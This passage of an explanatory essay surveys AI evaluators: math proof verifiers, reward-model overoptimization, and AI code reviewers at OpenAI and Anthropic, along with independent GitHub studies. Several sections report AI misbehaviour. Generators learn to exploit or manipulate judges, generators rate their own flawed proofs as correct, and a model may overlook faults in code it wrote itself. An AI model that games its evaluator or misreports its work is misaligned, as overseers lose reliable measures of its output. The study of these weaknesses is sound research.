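Shi and Jin tested the verifier on solutions to the AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers. On the 2024 problems, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training as its written reasoning grew longer, and a majority vote over 64 runs raised it to 97.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model without this training, scored 80.9%. Shi and Jin had used the 2024 contest to choose the final version of their verifier, so the 96.0% it reached with voting on the 2025 contest is a more reliable measure of its accuracy.

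It is hard to tell how much of this was fault-finding, because the verifier had to judge only the final answer and could have solved the problem itself and compared answers. Shi and Jin also gave it ten olympiad proofs, a kind of task it had not been trained on, and experts agreed with nine of its verdicts. It accepted both valid proofs and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones. This result is encouraging, although a verifier that rejected every proof would have scored eight.

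### When a model beats fixed rules

Heimdall's labels came from a fixed program, and many developers also use such programs as the evaluator. They are fast and consistent, and a confident explanation doesn't change their verdict. But they can fail when a correct answer has an unexpected form. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that math-verify, a common choice, couldn't match −4*n*i with −4i*n* when the two answers formatted the symbol i differently. It also failed to match two infinite products that differed only in using *n* or *m* as the index.

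They measured the effect on training by training the same small generator, Qwen3-4B-Base, on two sets of problems. Most answers in the first set, DeepScaleR, are numbers or simple expressions. The second set, the Principia Collection, has about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices, piecewise functions and similar objects. For each set they tried three sources of reward, all of which compared the generator's answer with a reference answer. The table gives the generator's average score after training on a range of mathematics and science benchmarks. Its average before training was 13.31.

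| Source of reward | Mostly numerical answers | Complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (fixed rules) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier (small model trained to compare answers) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (general model with instructions) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The best model beat the rules by less than two points when the answers were mostly numerical, but by more than 15 when they were complex, presumably because the rules then rejected so many correct answers that the generator had little to learn from. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had also written the problems and reference answers in the complex set, which may have helped it somewhat.

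However, a model is not always better than rules. Training with the small model built for this job left the generator worse than it had been before. Yet the small model had agreed with human annotators 83% of the time on a test of 168 disputed answers. A 17% error rate matters more in training than in a test, because training can reinforce the same errors thousands of times. On the same test, math-verify agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time. That figure is a poor measure of its general accuracy, because the team had picked cases where math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and o3 was usually right.

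### Labels from other models

When rules can't compare the answers and experts cost too much, a strong model can label the training data for an evaluator. In a second experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues had a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 solutions to each of a set of problems whose answers are hard to compare. GPT-OSS-120B marked each solution right or wrong, which gave 18,774 examples balanced between the two. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to match those labels. This judge supplied the rewards for training the small model, without seeing any reference answers.

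With the trained judge, the generator's average on five mathematics contests rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. It reached 41.9% with Qwen3-32B as the judge before that training, and 41.3% with GPT-OSS-120B. The trained judge did at least as well as the model that had labeled its data, though a lead of about two points on five contests is too small to be sure of. It probably did this well because it had been trained on the same generator's mistakes.

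The team also trained a version of the judge that sees reference answers and compared it with math-verify. On problems with answers that rules can compare, the generator reached 40.9% with the trained judge and 39.6% with math-verify. Where rules are unreliable, it reached 43.2% with the judge and 35.7% with math-verify, barely above its starting score. The team chose the second group because its answers are hard to check with rules, so that choice partly explains the size of the gap. Fixed rules remain a sensible choice for numerical answers, and a capable model is worth the extra compute when a correct answer can take many forms.

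Evaluators can also clean up data produced by other models. Shi and Jin ran Heimdall on 8,192 problems with machine-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public training set. It rejected nearly half with high confidence. The researchers checked ten of the rejected items by hand, and all were faulty. NuminaMath's creators had already noticed that this part of the data slightly hurt the models they trained on it.

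### DeepSeekMath-V2: learning to judge proofs

For proofs, a reward has to come from judging the argument itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, describes a complete method for this. The team at the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had one of its models write candidate proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of them, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

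A made-up example shows what happens next. The problem is to prove that *p*² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime *p* greater than 3. The proof factors *p*² − 1 into (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1). One of the three consecutive numbers *p* − 1, *p* and *p* + 1 is divisible by 3, and it can't be *p*, so the product is divisible by 3. The next step is that both factors are even, so the product is divisible by 8. This step has a gap, because two even numbers guarantee only a factor of 4. One more sentence would repair it by stating that one of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4, which supplies the missing factor of 2. Suppose an expert therefore scores the proof 0.5.

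**Training the verifier.** The verifier reads the proof, lists any faults and gives a score *s*′. If the expert's score is *s*, the reward is

$$R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

where the first factor is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives the example proof 0.5 earns the full reward of 1, and one that gives it 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

This formula also gives the full reward to a verifier that scores the proof 0.5 because it reports a nonexistent mistake in the argument about divisibility by 3. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to score the verifier's analyses too, with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verdict. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score,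 so that reporting the nonexistent mistake earns 0 and reporting the real gap still earns 1.

With this change, the average quality score of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, and the verifier had just been trained to get high scores from it, so some of the increase may not reflect better analyses.

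**Training the generator.** The verifier's score then served as the reward for a proof generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found a flaw. So they made the generator submit a self-assessment with every proof and rewarded both. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the total. The other 0.24 depends on whether the self-assessment gives the same score as the verifier and names real faults. For the example, the rewards come out as follows, if a false claim of correctness gets no credit from the meta-verifier:

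| What the generator submits | Reward |
|---|---|
| The flawed proof, with a claim that it is complete | 0.38 |
| The flawed proof, with the gap pointed out | 0.62 |
| The repaired proof, correctly rated as complete | 1.00 |

The reward is higher for admitting the gap than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it, so the generator learns to look for faults in its own work and repair them before it submits.

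**Labeling new proofs.** As the generator improves, its remaining errors get harder to see, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Expert labeling would be slow, so the team automated it. The verifier analyzes each new proof several times, and repeated meta-verification decides by majority whether each reported fault is real. Suppose five of eight analyses miss the gap in the example and three report it. If meta-verification confirms those three reports and the procedure requires, say, two, the proof gets the label 0.5, whereas a majority vote among the analyses would have passed it. A proof gets the label 1 only if no reported fault is confirmed. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out of the data.

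The procedure relies on a suspected error being easier to confirm than to find, which is the second gap that Nie and colleagues expect. If each analysis had an independent 30% chance of catching the error, at least one of eight would catch it 94% of the time. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

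For the contests, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. It started each problem with 64 candidate proofs and analyzed each one 64 times, which already makes 4,096 analyses. It then paired the best proofs with analyses, mostly ones that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. This went on for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the top-scoring proofs:

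| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 points |

The two olympiad scores were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The Putnam and Chinese problems had been public for about a year, so the model's training data may have included discussions of them. This is less likely to explain the IMO result. Because humans graded the solutions, these scores are much stronger evidence than the team's comparison on 91 high-school problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's own verifier graded that comparison, and the DeepSeek model had been trained to get high scores from it.

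The contests also give some evidence about the verifier. All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed every check, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. A verifier should behave this way on open problems, where there is no known solution to compare against. But the sample is small. Even if one in ten proofs that passed every check were wrong, there would be about a 12% chance that all 20 were correct.

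Other teams soon built on the approach. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained with a similar second check, and *ProofVerifier* (2026) also tries to judge proofs in ordinary language. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, released a system, based on the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, that also writes, checks and revises proofs without a proof assistant. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal.

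### Learning to please the evaluator

In the DeepSeekMath-V2 scheme, a flawed proof receives the full 1.00 if the verifier misses the flaw and the generator's self-assessment matches the verifier's. Every trained evaluator has this weakness, because a wrong answer it accepts scores as well as a right one. The harder a developer trains against the evaluator, the more such answers the generator is likely to find.

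Gao and colleagues studied the resulting decline in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring quality with human judges would have taken too many labels, so they used one reward model in place of the judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. They saw the decline both when they trained a generator against an imitation and when they only used the imitation to pick the best of many answers. Cobbe and colleagues had probably run into the same problem when their results got worse beyond 400 candidates.

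More training data for the evaluator postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rough formula for the improvement that an evaluator can support:

$$\text{gain in real quality} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Here *M* is the number of comparisons between answers in the evaluator's training data, and *K* measures how far optimization has moved the generator from its original behavior. Optimization brings real improvement until *K* reaches about log *M*. Beyond that, the evaluator provides no more useful information, and further optimization mostly exploits its errors. By this formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by only about 9%. The formula fit the team's experiments closely, but those used a large reward model in place of people and covered general chatbot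 prompts, so it may not hold exactly for proofs.

Evaluators that reason in writing before they judge are harder to fool, but they can still be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained generators against judges that reason and judges that don't, then had a stronger model grade the results. Generators trained against the judges that didn't reason soon learned to exploit them, and their grades from the stronger model fell. Generators trained against the reasoning judges earned high grades from the stronger model, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these generators had learned to manipulate judges instead of answering well. One small generator won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against a much more capable model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Adding a second AI evaluator may therefore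 fail to expose the manipulation, because the same trick can work on both.

Shao and colleagues guard against this by retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs, so a trick that works in one round may fail in the next. This protection depends on a person or an automated check catching the trick. Under automatic labeling, a proof whose flaw every analysis misses gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to treat it as correct.

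## 2025 to early 2026: AI code reviewers enter daily use

Unlike a training program, which acts on every verdict from a reward model, a developer can ignore an AI code reviewer's comments or switch the tool off. To get AI reviewers into daily use, companies had to build ones that developers would tolerate on every pull request. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they did this. OpenAI published an account of the reviewer in its coding agent, Codex, in December 2025, and Anthropic released Code Review for its agent, Claude Code, in March 2026.

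### From pull request to comment

A developer can ask for a Codex review by writing "@codex review" in a comment on a pull request, or a team can have Codex review every new pull request automatically. The fastest way to review a pull request is to give a model only the diff, the list of lines that the author added or removed, but a harmless-looking diff can break code elsewhere. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) gives the example of a one-line cleanup that renames a notification from "completed" to "done". The new code compiles, but another OpenAI product, which doesn't appear in the diff, still listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification.

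OpenAI therefore gave the Codex reviewer access to the whole repository, where all of a project's code is stored, and let it run code to check for possible bugs. To check whether a function fails on an empty list, for instance, it can call the function with one. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how much this helps, in which people judged review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, a general model, found many serious problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for review, did better still.

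The human judgments in this comparison are uncertain. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says that OpenAI hired very experienced engineers as judges, but even they found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. More than once, Trębacz dismissed a comment as wrong and discovered only after an hour of investigating that Codex was right.

Codex posts its review on the pull request, as a human reviewer would. On GitHub it reports only problems in the two most urgent classes, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's documentation.

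### When a comment is worth posting

CriticGPT's search could trade precision against recall, but its developers had no users to lose. Trębacz and colleagues put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to post the comments with the highest expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} \;-\; C_{\text{check}} \;-\; P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

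Here *C*<sub>saved</sub> is the loss that the developer avoids by learning of a real fault now, *C*<sub>check</sub> is the effort of finding out whether the comment is right, and *C*<sub>false alarm</sub> is the further damage if it is wrong. OpenAI has not published values for these, but minutes of a developer's time can illustrate them. Suppose a comment has a 90% chance of being right, would save an hour of later repairs, takes five minutes to check and wastes another ten if it is wrong. Its value is 0.9 × 60 − 5 − 0.1 × 10, or +48 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. Suppose a second comment, about a minor matter, has a 30% chance of being right and would save only ten minutes. With the same times for checking and false alarms, its value is 0.3 × 10 − 5 − 0.7 × 10, or −9 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

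Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth posting:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

With the same minutes, the threshold is 75% for the small matter but only 21% for the fault that would take an hour to repair. So the rule doesn't by itself favor precision, because for serious faults it justifies posting a comment even when the comment is probably wrong. The case for precision depends on counting the full loss from a false alarm, including the chance that a developer who has read several wrong comments will skip the next one, which could be right. Raising the time lost to a false alarm from 10 minutes to 60 lifts the threshold for the serious fault from 21% to 54%.

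Trębacz and colleagues call their balance "an opinionated guess" and let teams change it. A team can set the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems or as many as it can find, and can put standing instructions in a file in the repository. The right setting depends on the code. For example, a correct comment about a typo in a researcher's private notebook may be worse than no comment.

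In July 2026 OpenAI extended these instructions to rules about a particular code base, such as one that forbids renaming the notification in Srikanth's example. OpenAI's test suite mixed known violations of such rules with safe changes that resembled them. With the rules, the reviewer made 98% of the required comments, against 58.3% for a baseline. Because the rules described what to look for, the 98% is weak evidence of the reviewer's recall for faults that nobody has foreseen. Srikanth also found that broadly worded rules easily produced noise, and recommended a few narrow ones that state both what to avoid and what to do instead.

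### A different evaluator for training

OpenAI also uses automated checks as rewards when it trains Codex to write code. One evaluator could in principle both supply these rewards and review code, but Trębacz and colleagues advise against it.

The formula explains most of the difference. During training no person reads the comments, so checking one takes no human time, and the only harm from a false alarm is that the generator loses some reward it should have kept. If that loss counts as one minute, the threshold for reporting a fault that would take an hour to repair falls below 2%. A reward model can therefore report nearly every possible fault it finds, but a reviewer that did the same would raise more false alarms than developers could tolerate. A reward model can also receive extra information about the task, including exactly what the code should do. A deployed reviewer often has to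 guess what the developer intended, and it needs to avoid objecting to deliberate choices.

A generator may also learn to write code that its evaluator scores highly, even if the code is no better. Trębacz and colleagues expect that a generator trained too hard against a reward model may start writing overly cautious or stylized code. A reviewer that shared the reward model's preferences would approve that code.

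Experiments with fixed rules by Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that too many false alarms can still spoil the training. A reward model for code can be much stricter than a reviewer, but only while good code still gets clearly higher rewards than bad code.

### What OpenAI measured in use

By October 2025 the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. OpenAI also ran it on every internal pull request. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, although developers who react may not be typical.

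The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages are an imperfect measure of the reviewer's precision, because an author may make a harmless change to avoid an argument or leave a real fault for later. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer is less precise on Codex's code, or that people take less care over code they didn't write.

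The comparison matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and training could unintentionally teach it to write faults that it overlooks in review. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this, so they track how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in each kind of code. They judge it similarly effective on both. This is weak reassurance, because a fault that the reviewer overlooks produces no comment and so can't lower the share of comments that authors act on. Overlooked faults would lower the share of pull requests that receive a comment, but better code would lower it too.

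A separate experiment tested whether checking code takes less inference compute than writing it. The team collected faults in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then let a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, use different numbers of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and counted how many of these faults it found. It found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. Allowing more tokens mainly reduced false alarms. The result supports the idea of a generation-verification gap.

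However, the reviewer did worse on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. This is some evidence that a model has more trouble detecting faults in its own code, and it is more direct evidence than authors' reactions. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the list contains only faults that people had already confirmed, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer was right when it reported something new. The list also probably leaves out many faults that AI reviewers tend to miss, since an earlier AI reviewer found the ones on it.

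Trębacz had also begun to see developers treat a review without complaints as a sign that the code was safe to release. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes afterwards, which suggests that the reviewer did more good than this reliance did harm. OpenAI gives no figure for the decline.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic built its reviewer after the amount of code per engineer had tripled in a year and many pull requests were getting only a quick skim. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's documentation, describes what happens once a pull request opens:

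1. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault.
2. A verification step checks every suspected fault against how the code actually behaves and discards the false alarms.
3. The system merges duplicates and ranks what is left. "Important" marks a bug to fix before merging, "nit" a minor problem, and "pre-existing" a bug that was there before the pull request.
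4. It posts each finding on the line concerned, with a summary and an explanation of how it confirmed the problem.

Because the system searches for faults and verifies them in separate steps, it can aim for recall first and precision afterwards. Suppose the agents report 40 suspected faults, of which 10 are real. Posting them all would give a precision of 25%. If the verification step keeps 9 of the 10 real faults and discards 28 of the 30 false ones, the developer sees 11 comments, 9 of them right, for a precision of 82%. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the verification step only confirms or rejects reported faults, so it can't recover one that every agent missed.

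Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a related tool that goes further by independently reproducing every fault before reporting it. A developer starts it by hand before merging a substantial change. A review typically takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $5 to $25.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes two problems the automatic reviewer caught. One was a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed it. The other was an older bug in TrueNAS, open-source storage software, that silently erased the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronized. The reviewer found it while checking a pull request that reorganized nearby encryption code, although the bug was outside the changed lines.

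A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs 15 to 25 dollars. For a company that values a developer's time at 100 dollars an hour, a review has to save 9 to 15 minutes, plus the time spent reading its comments, to pay for itself. One prevented outage could pay for hundreds of reviews, but a team that makes many small changes may find most reviews poor value. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* collected reactions from developers, several of whom doubted that the time and price would suit teams that make many changes. The wait may bother developers as much as the price. Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare complained about the delay from an in-house AI reviewer that usually takes a couple of minutes.

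Before Anthropic adopted the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments. Afterwards 54% did. The increase shows that far more changes were getting some scrutiny, which was the purpose, but a reviewer that commented at random would also have raised the figure. Anthropic's breakdown by size says a little more:

| Size of pull request | Share with findings | Average number of findings |
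|---|---|---|
| Under 50 changed lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 changed lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Large pull requests get more findings than small ones, but fewer per line. Pull requests under 50 lines average 0.5 findings, or more than 10 per 1,000 lines, while those over 1,000 lines average 7.5, or fewer than 7.5 per 1,000. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may miss more in them. Anthropic assigns more agents to large changes, which should help, but the published figures can't show whether that is enough.

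### What "marked incorrect" measures

Anthropic reported that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. They may not have marked every incorrect finding, so the actual error rate could be higher.

Suppose the reviewer posts 1,000 findings and 200 of them are wrong. If engineers mark only one in 25 of the wrong findings and ignore the rest, they will mark 8, or 0.8% of the total. The published figure is therefore compatible with a precision of either 80% or 99%. To tell which is closer, someone would have to investigate a random sample of findings, including those that nobody complained about.

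Engineers can also misjudge findings. They may reject a correct one, as Trębacz did at first, or accept a plausible wrong one and make a needless change. Anthropic doesn't explain how its engineers marked findings for the March figure. In the product, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the documentation tells users to click thumbs-down if a finding was "wrong or noisy". A count of thumbs-down clicks would therefore mix false alarms with correct remarks that weren't worth making. Developers in a hurry to merge may not click either button.

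The figure also doesn't measure recall, since nobody can mark a bug that the reviewer didn't report. But it is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's engineers tolerated the reviewer. They saw its findings on nearly every pull request, and would probably have complained more often if a large share had been obviously wrong. Getting engineers to tolerate an AI reviewer had been the main obstacle to using one.

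InfoQ quoted the AI researcher Nir Zabari, who objected that Anthropic had not said what each agent looks for or why the system is better than its competitors. It also quoted another commenter, who thought that having Claude review code written by Claude didn't meet even a minimum standard of safety. The second objection is too strong if a person still reads the code as carefully as before, because Claude's review can then only add to what the person finds, even if it has blind spots. The objection is much more serious if nobody else reads the code.

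### From comments to approvals

In March 2026 Anthropic said that people still decided whether to approve a pull request, and Code Review could not block a merge. Within months the company's own Claude Code team had moved away from both rules, largely because of the volume of changes. Anthropic's main repository went from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At the list price, reviewing 30,000 changes once each would cost at least $450,000 a day.

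*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process as it stood in October. Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change before a pull request opens. After it opens, several agents look for bugs, verifiers vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. Any open finding blocks the merge. A classifier then estimates the change's risk and decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people, although some parts of the code always require a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author. In an interview Simon Willison published in July, the team said people still reviewed critical changes by hand, while it increasingly left the product's outer layers to automated review.

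From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled in number, and the share it had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. The revert rate is better evidence than engineers' reactions, because a revert usually means that something went wrong in practice. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%, a small increase for twice the output.

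The reviewer's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine, because the model that writes the code may also have improved over the same months. The team also releases many changes behind flags, which can turn a feature off without removing its code, so some faults don't require a revert. A fairer test would randomly assign comparable pull requests to human or automated review and follow both groups for months.

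Automated review has also created a new kind of waste. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) cites two examples from the team's account: a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. When agents both find and fix problems, each fix gives the reviewer something new to comment on, and the agents don't tire and stop as people would. Anthropic's documentation suggests instructing the reviewer to report only important bugs after the first round.

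On November 23, 2026, Anthropic began selling a version of this process to other companies. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a product that combines Code Review with two new agents in beta. Code Review had by then left its trial phase and offered quick, standard and deep reviews. One of the new agents fixes failed tests and responds to review comments, but can't approve its own work. The other approves pull requests under a policy the team writes, which can let routine changes through without a person's approval. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to run the approving agent in an observe-only mode first. Cloudflare already lets its AI reviewer withhold approval. In 2026 the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations of the company's engineering standards, about 7% of them serious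 enough to hold up a change.

Agents that fix the problems AI reviewers find also make those reviewers harder to evaluate. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that, on the Claude Code team, an agent has often dealt with a reviewer's finding before the author returns to the pull request. When OpenAI counted the comments that led authors to change their code, a person had usually at least judged the change worth making. If an agent makes the change automatically, the same count measures only how often one AI system acted on another's advice.

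## 2026: what independent studies of AI code review found

OpenAI and Anthropic assessed their AI reviewers largely on their own engineers' work, with measures they had chosen. Outside researchers mostly study GitHub, where anyone can read the pull requests of public projects and see what happened after each comment. They can rarely tell which model a tool was running or why a developer ignored its comments, but they can compare tools from many companies with human reviewers.

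### How often developers take AI suggestions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made and 56.5% of those that people made. A suggestion here means replacement text for particular lines, which the pull request's author can commit directly. It counted as adopted only if a later commit changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, nobody reverted the change and the project merged the pull request.

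The gap in adoption rates was about as wide for suspected defects as for general improvements, so a difference in subject matter doesn't explain it. It has more to do with how often AI agents make suggestions. They did so in 57% of the conversations they started, while people did so in only 21%. Developers adopted roughly 14,600 suggestions from AI agents and 14,500 from people, but they rejected about 73,000 from AI agents and only about 11,000 from people.

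A suggestion that nobody adopts may still point to a real fault. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%, but in another 24% the developer made a different fix. If the sample were typical, those different fixes would account for about 20% of all AI suggestions, on top of the 16.6% that developers adopted. It may not be typical, because around 86% of the conversations that AI agents start end without a reply.

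OpenAI reported that authors changed their code after 46% to 53% of Codex's comments, about three times the rate for the tools in this study, but the two rates measure different things. OpenAI counted a comment if the author changed the code in response, whether or not the change followed suggested text. On GitHub, Codex also reports only urgent problems, while the open-source sample mixes 16 tools with different settings.

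Zhong and colleagues' broader measure, which is closer to OpenAI's, is the share of conversations that led to a related change in the merged code. For human-written code, it was 24.5% when an AI agent started the conversation and 47.6% when a person did, before any further exchange between people and AI. Both figures are below the 53% that OpenAI reported for Codex on human-written code. However, OpenAI's count was probably more lenient and its users may respond to more comments, so the comparison doesn't show that Codex reviews better than people do.

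The direction of the gap is better established than its size. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI tools. Neither comparison shows how good the newest AI reviewers are. Zhong's data end in 2025, and comments people wrote with AI help and posted from their own accounts count as human.

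### Faster decisions and a doubtful measure of quality

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, the same group (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. They split each project's history into three periods: before AI review, with language models that commented on changes, and with agents that could also look up context and run tools.

Speed here means the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines of changed code. In projects that adopted AI review gradually, this fell from 8.5 days before AI to 6.0 in the agent period, and in those that moved quickly to agents it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. A third group had used the earlier language models on almost every pull request, and its speed did not change significantly.

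Dividing time by the size of the change complicates this result. A 100-line change that takes one day scores 10 days per thousand lines, while a 200-line change that also takes one day scores 5. In the projects that sped up, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, which alone would improve the score. But reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were also less likely to last more than two days, whatever the size of the change, so at least part of the gain seems real.

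Zhong and colleagues also concluded that faster reviews were not better. They had no count of missed bugs, so they looked for six warning signs known as review smells, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing explanation. Once projects had AI reviewers, 78% to 94% of pull requests with AI involvement had at least one smell, compared with 69% to 76% of those reviewed only by people.

Most of this difference comes from a smell called "review buddies", which applies when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. When both are people, it may mean they have stopped questioning each other's work. An AI reviewer that a team turns on for every pull request meets the definition automatically, however good its reviews are. The smell affected 16% of human-only reviews and 53% to 60% of reviews with AI. I don't think this gap is much evidence that reviews with AI are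 better or worse.

The conversations give a better reason for concern, which is that some of the extra speed may come from people checking less. When an agent started the review, it usually summarized the change, and a person then ended the review with one short comment. The project merged one change after a person commented, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

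### AI tools that review AI-written code

Public data support the vendor-sponsored survey that Kerner reported. Agents review their own code in many pull requests, though most AI-written pull requests show no sign of it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million AI-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 208,145 cases, the same product, usually GitHub's Copilot, had both written and reviewed the code.

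If tools went easy on their own product's code, we might expect them to comment on it less. Three of the four tools with enough data commented on it more:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, own product's code | Comments per pull request, other products' code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

This doesn't rule out self-preference. The pull requests in the two columns differ in size, language and project, and a few with very many comments account for most of the gap. A tool could also comment often on its own code and still miss the faults that matter. Products also don't match models one to one, since two products may use the same model and one product may use several.

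Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a better test, in which researchers insert known defects into realistic pull requests and compare reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model or an independent one. OpenAI's finding that its reviewer had lower recall on Codex-written code is closer to such a test than any count of comments.

Researchers disagree about how much people still check AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at merged pull requests and followed them for longer. It found that the share of AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early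 2026, the usual rate for human-written code.

The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the AI-written pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. I would count the developer as the author, because they asked for the change and want it merged.

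In a study presented at the 2026 Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR), Chowdhury and Ferdous compared AI-written pull requests reviewed only by automated tools with those reviewed only by people. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests in the first group and 68.4% of the 1,176 in the second. All came from a public collection, and their reviews contained comments but no formal approval or request for changes.

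The paper attributes part of the gap to unhelpful comments. In 60% of the 98 abandoned pull requests it examined, fewer than a third of the comments contained words that suggest a serious problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. But the paper doesn't score merged pull requests this way, so we can't tell whether their comments were better. A keyword search also misses correct comments that don't use those words, such as "this uses last year's tax rate".

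The sample is also a problem because the tool with the most abandoned pull requests, 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security scanner, which is not a general code reviewer. Maintainers may also ignore a pull request because they don't want the change. It will then have only automated comments and will probably never be merged, regardless of those comments.

### A company that doubled its output

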